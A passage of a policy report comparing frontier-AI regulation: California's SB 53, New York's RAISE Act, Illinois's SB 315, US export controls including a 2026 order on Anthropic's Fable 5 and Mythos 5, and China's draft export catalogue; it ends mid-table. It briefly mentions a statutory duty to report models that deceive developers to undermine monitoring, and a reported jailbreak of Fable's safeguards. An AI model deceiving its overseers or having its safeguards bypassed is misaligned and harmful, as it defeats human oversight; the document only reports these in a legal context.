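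The law also leaves the content of the framework largely to the large developer. The developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so it has a reason to write a vague one.

The rule on reporting stolen weights is a clearer weakness. Under SB 53, theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so thieves could copy an unreleased model and pass it around for months before the developer had to tell the state. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any theft, escape or accidental release of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. California narrowed the requirement on purpose, since the committee lists the focus on actual harm among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

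Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to undermine its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The incidents of 2026, in which unreleased models did harm, were an early test of the internal-use duties.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and notify the state of incidents, but only large ones face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

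### One model, two companies

Training Heron took about an eighth of SB 53's compute threshold. Suppose company A trains a model with ten times as much compute, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and publishes only the base weights. Company B downloads them and makes an assistant with another 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 5% of what company A used and about the same proportion that DeepSeek needed for R1.

Company A is a frontier developer and the upload counts as deployment, so the company must publish a transparency report on the base model. If it is a large developer, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't specifically require company A to test what the base model could do after someone else has trained it further, but the company would have to run such tests if it had committed to them in its own framework.

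Company B's assistant is probably a frontier model too, since the definition counts the original training run. But company B is not a frontier developer, because the compute it "has used, or intends to use" is 6 per cent of the threshold. The company could offer the assistant to millions of people without publishing a transparency report or reporting incidents under SB 53, even if it had billions of dollars in revenue.

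California could argue otherwise, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run. On that reading, company B would take on company A's compute along with its weights. But the person must have used the compute, and company B never ran company A's training. The counting rule also seems meant to add up one developer's own stages of training.

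SB 1047 would have treated this case differently. At the same chip prices, company B's work would cost about $11 million, so its assistant would count as a derivative under the bill. Company A would have had to consider such versions before it published anything.

Suppose company A publishes a checkpoint 70 per cent of the way through the run, after 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and company B completes the run with the remaining 3.6 × 10²⁵. Company A is already a frontier developer because it started the run intending to pass the threshold. But the checkpoint is not a frontier model on the plain wording, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Company A therefore does not have to publish a transparency report when it uploads the checkpoint.

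Company B's finished model took a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so it would be a frontier model. But company B hasn't itself used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on the model. In the EU, company B would be the provider under the one-third rule.

If company A had always planned to stop at the checkpoint, it wouldn't be a frontier developer either, so the finished model would be a frontier model with no frontier developer.

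| What company A publishes | Company B's own compute (operations) | Is company A a frontier developer? | Is company B? | Who must publish a transparency report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | Company A, on the base model |
| 70% checkpoint of a run it intends to finish | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Nobody, for the checkpoint or company B's model |
| The same checkpoint, having always planned to stop there | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Nobody |
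| The same checkpoint, having always planned to stop there | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Company B, on its finished model |

In the last row company B uses three times as much compute as the checkpoint contains, the proportion Cursor claims for Composer 2.

Other parts of the law may not cover the checkpoint either. SB 53 defines a "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model, so the requirement to describe how a company secures unreleased weights doesn't strictly apply until the training run passes 10²⁶ operations, though a company is unlikely to wait until then to secure its servers. The whistleblower rules are broader, because they cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. An employee responsible for managing these risks could therefore report a dangerous checkpoint to the state's Attorney General.

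Some of these omissions were deliberate. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and it acknowledged in its findings that their models may need further legislation. Dropping the derivatives clause also fits the committee's description of SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". The omission of divided training runs looks more like an oversight. It exempts company B however rich it is, and it can leave no one responsible for a model above the legislature's threshold.

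### Who can change the definitions

SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency change the compute thresholds by regulation starting in 2027, but not the $100 million minimum. An earlier draft of SB 53 would similarly have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. According to the committee, this power was removed in response to opponents' concerns.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send recommendations to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on them. The definitions in a May 2026 copy of the code from Counsel Stack, a legal database, matched those the legislature had enacted.

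The department has to consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and look at thresholds in federal and international rules. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. A compute threshold meets these two criteria better than a test of capabilities. But the committee expected the department to consider factors other than compute and revenue, partly because more efficient training may let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

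The list doesn't include "deploy", so the required review doesn't cover the exception for development. The department could still fix the two-company problem through the other definitions. For example, it could recommend that anyone who materially modifies and deploys a frontier model count as its developer, regardless of how much compute they used. This would cover company B, but it would also cover hobbyists who fine-tune large models unless the new definition set a minimum for revenue or users.

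The drawback of relying on the legislature is delay. A state agency could change a threshold within months of a new training method appearing, whereas a recommendation made in January may need a bill, two votes and the governor's signature before it takes effect. The advantage is that elected politicians decide whom the law covers, and companies get more warning.

### New York removes distilled models

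New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original New York text had one advantage over California's law because it also covered some distilled models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that it also applied to models distilled from them if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distilled model didn't have to reach 10²⁶ operations itself.

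The amendment removed this clause and the $100 million condition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of a frontier model. New York therefore now covers a distilled model only if the model's own training passes the threshold.

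This changes little for cheap distillation. At Heron's prices, $5 million buys about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thousand times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model. The original clause mattered more for a company that spent, say, $18 million on a smaller version of its flagship. That version might be nearly as capable and have far more users, and the developer can now release it without a transparency report.

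New York also copied the words "has used, or intends to use", so the two-company example has the same result there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Company B also trains the model, but its compute is still below the threshold.

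In other ways New York is stricter than California:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they determine that one has happened or have reason to believe it.
- A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.
- The office can make rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting requirements.
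- A large developer's schedule for summaries of internal-use risks needs the office's agreement.

The disclosure statement applies earliest, because a company must file it even for a model it never plans to release. But it mainly identifies the developer and its offices, owners and contact people. It doesn't describe the model or its risks, and the civil penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

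The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so internal use in Manhattan would count. It exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. From 2028 the office will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the act. The office's power to make rules doesn't expressly include changing the definitions, so changing how the act treats distilled models would probably require another vote by the legislature.

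### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and has no clause on distillation. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. California had planned to require such audits from 2030 but removed the requirement from SB 53.

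| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Distilled models | Only if above 10²⁶ operations | Only if above 10²⁶ operations | Only if above 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement before developing or operating a model | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year |
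| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| First report that can recommend changes to scope | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents and bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The audit covers the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of risks from internal use. The audit is especially useful for unreleased models, because the state would otherwise depend almost entirely on what the company chose to tell it.

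The auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are safe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so outsiders will at least learn about major failures to comply.

Illinois also changed two definitions that affect base models and checkpoints. One is the definition of "deploy", which has an exception for research as well as development and evaluation. A developer that published a very large model for researchers could argue that it hadn't deployed the model, even though anyone else could download the same files.

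Illinois's definition of a frontier developer also omits the words "has used, or intends to use". It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with computing power that meets the threshold. Company B trains a model, and the total passes 10²⁶ operations if the original run counts, so its exemption is less certain in Illinois than in California or New York. But the drafters may just have wanted a shorter sentence, and it would be odd for Illinois to cover many more companies by leaving out a phrase.

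Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements from January 2028. The transparency reports have no separate start date, so they seem to apply from 2027. A large developer would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028. Most could probably use the framework they already publish for California.

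Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty under the Illinois law at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, since the largest developers operate in all three states. If so, the gaps in those laws also have a nearly national effect. A company that completes someone else's frontier model with its own modest training run probably doesn't have to report to California or New York, and has a fair argument that it needn't report to Illinois.

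## US export controls: from model weights in 2025 to hosted access in 2026

Unlike the state laws, which apply to developers above a certain size, federal export controls apply to transfers. A small company can therefore need a licence, and sending a private copy to a single customer can count as a transfer. In January 2025 the US government wrote a rule that put model weights under export control for the first time but did not cover hosted access. It dropped the rule four months later, before most of it had taken effect. In June 2026 it relied on the same body of law to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's hosted models. Lawyers still disagree about whether it had the power to do so.

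### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them, and Part 734 contains the main definitions.

Sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, whether by ship or by email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, called a "deemed export". The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in San Francisco who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague has, legally, exported it to India. (American citizens and lawful permanent residents aren't foreign persons.)

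A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. Deemed exports don't include object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read.

The bureau keeps a list of controlled items. A company can send an unlisted item to most customers without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or certain military users. The bureau can also send a company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, saying that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

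The regulations normally don't cover published material. Software or technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on an open website. The regulations still cover some published encryption software and published files that machines can use to make guns. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, connects the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exclusion is also practical, because requiring a licence to send a file to Brazil achieves little if anyone there can download it.

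The results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them, so a university team could probably share checkpoints with foreign colleagues before a public release like Pythia's. The exemption ends if the team or its sponsor decides to keep the weights private.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list. A company would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training, including fine-tuning and other later training, had taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

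The rule made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they followed specified security measures. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for other recipients. It explained that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do.

The control also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to the US regulations. Fine-tuning or quantising such a model would not exempt it.

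The bureau left out three things on purpose:

- **Hosted access.** The rule put no new restrictions on apps or APIs, because the bureau wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced models without holding the weights. China's draft export controls of October 2026 also leave online access out.
- **Open weights.** The bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that open models' benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed their risks for the time being.
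- **Closed models weaker than the best open one.** Nobody would have much reason to steal them. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved, even if a foreign company had released the best one.

Together, these exclusions meant that a developer might need a licence to send weights to one company in Brazil but not to publish them for everyone. The bureau accepted this and promised to keep monitoring the risks from open models.

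### Further training and unfinished weights

The rule treated models built from published weights separately. If a company downloaded an open model, trained it further and kept the result private, the new model stayed outside the control as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure was the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the fixed limit as 2.5 × 10²⁵, which makes a difference only if the reference figure is below 10²⁶.

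In the SB 53 example, company B built its assistant on company A's published base model. The assistant would have been exempt from the export control because its extra training used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the limit.

The result is different if company A publishes a checkpoint after 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations and company B adds the remaining 3.6 × 10²⁵. If the checkpoint is the best open model at the time, the limit for extra training is about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Company B's training exceeds that limit and brings the total above 10²⁶, so company B would need a licence to send its finished weights to most foreign customers. California does not require anyone to publish a report on that model. The federal rule avoided this gap because it counted the training a model had received, whoever had paid for it.

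The bureau's explanation of the control doesn't mention checkpoints or base models. But it defines parameters as any values learned in training, and it doesn't require the training to be complete. The control therefore covered a base model or a late checkpoint once training had passed 10²⁶ operations, but not an earlier checkpoint from the same run, because only operations already performed counted. For company A's run, the control would have applied from about 83 per cent of the way through.

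This looks more like an oversight than a choice. The bureau argued that foreign rivals without the weights would need thousands of advanced chips to train their own models. A company that receives company A's 70 per cent checkpoint needs far fewer chip-hours. At the prices used earlier for Heron, finishing the run costs about $67 million, compared with about $220 million for the full run.

The rule also did little to restrict distillation. A foreign company could legally collect answers from a hosted model and train a student model on them. Training the student would almost always take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the count excluded operations used to collect training data.

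Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

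On 17 August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's published regulations still contained the provision on foreign-made weights, with its reference to 4E091. A company reading only the regulations might think the control was in force.

### The letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Fable 5, a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

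Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department adviser, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The government was worried because a company, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was mostly asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

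The legal basis became clearer on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, it was an "is informed" letter that required a licence for the two models. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

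The cited regulation fits the order poorly. It restricts military intelligence uses in a few countries, which doesn't obviously justify barring a nurse in Canada, and the letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government has fairly regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it has never issued one this broad.

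The government relaxed the order in stages. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick wrote that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5. They regained access while Fable 5, the public model, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained unavailable.

The Trump administration fully lifted its export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN; Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, which confirmed that exporting either model no longer required a licence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* (Hindustan Times) quotes Lutnick as saying that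 Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic therefore accepted some government involvement in later releases, although no court had decided whether the original order was lawful.

### Does answering a prompt release a model?

When someone abroad sends a prompt to a model hosted in the United States, the developer sends back an answer and keeps the weights. The same happens when the user is a foreigner in the United States. For the export rules to cover this, the Commerce Department would have to show that the developer had sent the model out of the country to the first user or released it to the second.

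The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it has done neither. A user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it reveals nothing, and that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily one either. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. On this view, Commerce had no authority to stop foreigners in the United States from using Fable, but it could still restrict employees who work directly with the weights.

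Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation. If a foreign company can train a copy of a model on its answers to enough questions, access gives the company much of what the weights would. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories use distillation to extract its models' abilities. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 suggest that the technique can work well.

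The essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code. An expert can sometimes do this, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations still leave object code out of deemed exports. The essay argues that answering a prompt likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

The comparison is good but not perfect, because distillation produces a different model with some of the same abilities and doesn't recover the original weights. This weakens Commerce's case on the wording further, since the answers reveal less of the original technology than object code does. But it somewhat strengthens the policy case, because the foreign company may not care whose weights it ends up with.

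Even so, distillation is a poor reason to ban every foreign user. A dataset like DeepSeek's takes hundreds of thousands of answers to make, so a limit on volume would target distillation more precisely. A ban based on nationality also wouldn't stop an American from collecting the answers and sending them abroad. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the order did nothing to prevent such forwarding and that users can hide their location with a VPN.

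Rozenshtein suggests an alternative argument that doesn't depend on whether the model itself is released. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Mythos writes instructions for using a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might themselves be controlled technology, and the developer has clearly released them to the user.

This seems a sounder basis for controlling a particular answer than for blocking a whole model, because most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein himself says that a complete ban would depend on whether Anthropic's filters reliably stopped the dangerous answers, which the company and the government disagreed about. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter named the two models but didn't specify any type of output or identify the controlled items involved. It also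 points out that an answer the model hasn't written yet is at most potential access to technology.

The essay suggests that Anthropic could have defended itself with the exclusion for published software. That defence looks weak, because the public could use Fable but couldn't copy it or pass it on. It still creates a problem for Commerce, because if answering a prompt counts as releasing the model, Anthropic had already released it to anyone with an account, which is close to publishing it. The company's terms of use might be the only remaining difference between that release and publication.

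In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill hadn't become law when Commerce sent its letter in June. Rozenshtein treats it as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover such use. But the bill concerns controlled technology, so it might not cover a hosted model unless the government also placed export controls on that model or its weights.

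The company Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce couldn't treat hosted access as a release, and that Fable and its outputs were informational materials with special legal protection. A week later, Commerce lifted the controls the company was challenging. Courts often dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to order, so the lawsuit may never settle what counts as a release.

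### Five transfers under three sets of rules

The table compares the ordinary regulations, without any special control on weights, with the 2025 rule and the 2026 letter. The first two are applied to a closed American model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the letter to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The recipients are Indian because India wasn't among the 18 allied places in the 2025 rule.

| Transfer | Ordinary rules | 2025 rule | 2026 letter |
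|---|---|---|---|
| A model hosted in the US answers a user in India | Probably not an export of the model | No new restriction | Licence needed if use counts as an export |
| The developer sends the finished weights to an Indian company | An export, normally without a licence | Licence needed and usually refused | Licence needed |
| An Indian employee in San Francisco opens the weights | Probably a deemed export, normally without a licence | No licence needed | Licence needed |
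| The developer publishes the weights | Outside the regulations | Outside the control | Unclear |
| The developer sends a 70% checkpoint to an Indian partner | An export, normally without a licence | No licence needed | Unclear, but probably not covered |

The 2025 rule and the letter differ most over employees. In the 2025 rule, the bureau exempted employees of companies based in the United States or the allied places, presumably because American laboratories rely heavily on foreign researchers. The letter had no such exemption. Rozenshtein warns that a control like the letter's could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and make it harder to recruit foreign talent.

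Opening weights may not be a deemed export, because weights are long lists of numbers that a computer uses and a person can't read, which makes them rather like object code. But Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat weights as technology, as did the 2025 rule. If that is right, an employee who downloads controlled weights receives controlled technology, but one who only chats with the model probably doesn't.

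It is unclear whether the letter applied to publishing Fable's weights. The regulations don't cover weights that are already public, but Fable's weren't. Commerce could have called uploading them an unlicensed export, and Anthropic could have replied that the regulations don't restrict publishing. A licence requirement for publishing weights would also face First Amendment objections.

The checkpoint exposes the most serious gap in the 2025 rule. At 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations, it is below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the developer can send it to the Indian partner without a licence under 4E091. If the partner finishes the run on chips covered by the American regulations, the total passes the threshold, and American export controls apply to the finished weights even though they were made in India. The partner may then need a licence to send them to another country, but it already has the model.

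The 2026 letter identified Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name rather than by compute, so it could have covered an early checkpoint of Mythos 5 only if Commerce persuaded a court that the checkpoint was the same model. Even so, a company that had just received such a letter would be unlikely to risk sending a checkpoint abroad.

Hosted access can also involve exporting weights. If an American company serves users in India from a data centre in Mumbai, it normally has to put a copy of the weights there. Under the 2025 rule, that copy could need a licence even though the users' conversations didn't. The bureau expected American developers to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service, but wanted this done only under strict security.

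### Where controls can still work after publication

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. It argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the most obvious candidate for control because, unlike a file, a chip has a serial number and a physical location that an inspector can visit. The 2025 rule restricted chips as well as weights, and the Commerce Department announced stronger chip controls on the same day it announced the end of the rule. Such controls can make it harder to run an open model for millions of users or to do a very large amount of further training on it.

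Restrictions designed to prevent the building of huge data centres are unlikely to stop small changes to a model, such as removing its refusals. They are unlikely even to stop someone from finishing a base model, which DeepSeek did with a few hundred chips.

A government can also control what companies make from published weights. The 2025 rule did this by bringing heavily retrained private versions back under control. This could stop an American company from sending its improved version of an open model to a foreign military contractor. It wouldn't stop the contractor from downloading and improving the original, or the company from publishing its version.

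## China's draft export controls of October 2026: weights covered, online access left out

In October 2026 China proposed export controls that are nearly the reverse of the American letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chinese developers would need a licence to send the weights of their strongest models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models online. China's earlier rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public inside the country, so they don't cover exports of weights.

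### What the 2023 measures left out

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API, according to *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The measures also apply to services provided from abroad to people in China, and the internet regulator can have these services blocked if they break the rules.

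A company that builds an app on someone else's model is responsible for its own service, even if the model's developer has already filed the model with the regulator. Unlike other laws, the measures would therefore apply to a firm that downloaded a base model, finished training it and offered it to the Chinese public as an assistant, however little compute the firm had used.

But the measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can train and test a model, and a company can give its own staff an AI tool, without meeting these requirements. Lawyers disagree about whether the measures cover services sold only to businesses, because the text doesn't define "the public".

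The measures also don't cover weights that people download abroad, since nobody is providing a service in China. A Chinese developer that posted only a base model for foreign users would probably have had no duties under the measures.

China's government seems to have been fairly relaxed about open weights at home. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials have little reason to fear dissidents using them. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the authorities closely monitor the platforms where dissidents would have to spread their message. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a clampdown.

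### Forty additions to an old list

The draft would change a catalogue of technologies that companies can't export or can export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology have revised it several times since 2001. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), China added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business to a US company. The last revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), added battery manufacturing.

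On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions: 23 on AI, 12 on solar power and 5 on biomedicine. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the main AI entries. The bans cover certain AI tools that write malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licence requirements cover strong general models, some AI agents, chip designs and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips.

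A large model can need a licence for any of four reasons.

| Test | Threshold | Which models meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Use of China's "important data", with two exceptions | Hard for outsiders to know |
| Training compute | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Four Chinese models |
| Ranking | Among the world's top ten when exported | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

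The counts of models come from ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, which relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

Accounts of the draft disagree about how the tests combine. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times said the draft would control models that use important data and also meet the size or ranking test. On that reading, a company could freely export a model of any size if it kept important data out of the training set. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), which analyses the draft entry by entry, treats the data test as separate and the other three as alternatives, so a model that meets any one of the four is controlled. Akin reads the draft the same way, and ChinaTalk agrees that the compute, size and ranking tests are alternatives.

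### How the four tests work

China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. The data test applies even if the data stays in China and only the weights leave. One exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other allows important data to make up to 0.1 per cent of the training data, provided that it doesn't substantially improve research on core technologies in its field, the developer takes security measures and the model doesn't reproduce it in its answers. If officials measured that share in tokens, the training data for a 15-trillion-token model could include up to 15 billion tokens of important data. The compute, size and ranking tests still apply to a model that qualifies for either exception.

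The compute threshold is the same as California's and probably won't matter for a while, because ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

The size test will matter sooner than the compute test because Chinese developers are short of chips and often build mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. One of the four models above two trillion parameters is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active at a time. Its developer would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, by the formula 6 × P × D with the active parameters as P. That is nearly twelve times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3-Base.

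A developer could get around the limit, though, by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters or by distilling a large model into a much smaller one. ChinaTalk points out the first workaround, but Chinese companies don't seem to be planning around the limit. Alibaba said in September that it intended to develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, based on overall performance, specialised skills, global usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures. Leaderboards often rank models differently. A cheap model that is popular with programmers could qualify on usage alone, even if dozens of others were more capable. Because the test applies at the time of export, a company with a model in ninth place could avoid meeting it by waiting for two competitors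 to overtake the model.

This test at least adjusts automatically as models improve. The ministries would have to update the two numerical thresholds, but unlike changing California's threshold, this wouldn't require a new bill. The Commerce Ministry has also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue as the field develops.

### Checkpoints, base models and modified versions

The draft expressly covers some unfinished weights. ChinaTalk's list of controlled technology for large models includes "key checkpoints" alongside weights, source code, architecture designs and methods for improving training or speeding up inference. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies to check whether they are sending any of these abroad, even if they aren't delivering a complete model.

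It isn't clear which checkpoints are "key". The word could cover every checkpoint saved late in training, or only those saved at the end of a stage such as pre-training.

For very large models, the size test makes it much harder to escape control by handing over an unfinished model before training ends. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through has used only 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and probably hasn't been ranked, but it already has all 2.4 trillion parameters. If it counts as a key checkpoint, the developer needs a licence to send it abroad. The American rule of 2025 had no size test, so it wouldn't have covered this model at any stage.

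The size test gives smaller models no such protection. Heron, with 100 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would stay below both numerical thresholds throughout its training. Its developer would need a licence only if Heron reached the top ten on some measure or had used important data.

A base model has as many parameters as the assistant built from it, so the size test applies equally to both. The ranking test may miss base models because leaderboards usually compare finished models. The data test may miss them too. Akin translates it as covering models "provided as services" after training on important data, which arguably excludes a base model that its developer has never offered to users.

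The tests also don't depend on how much a company has changed a model. Suppose a firm in Shanghai fine-tunes Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, and sells the new weights to a bank in Singapore without publishing them. The firm would probably need a licence, even though it changed the model very little, because the new weights are not public and still exceed the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. A firm in Singapore could download Kimi K3 and do the same work without a licence.

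### Five ways of supplying a model abroad

In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. The table shows how this applies to a model that meets at least one of the four tests.

| How the developer supplies the model | Treatment under the draft |
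|---|---|
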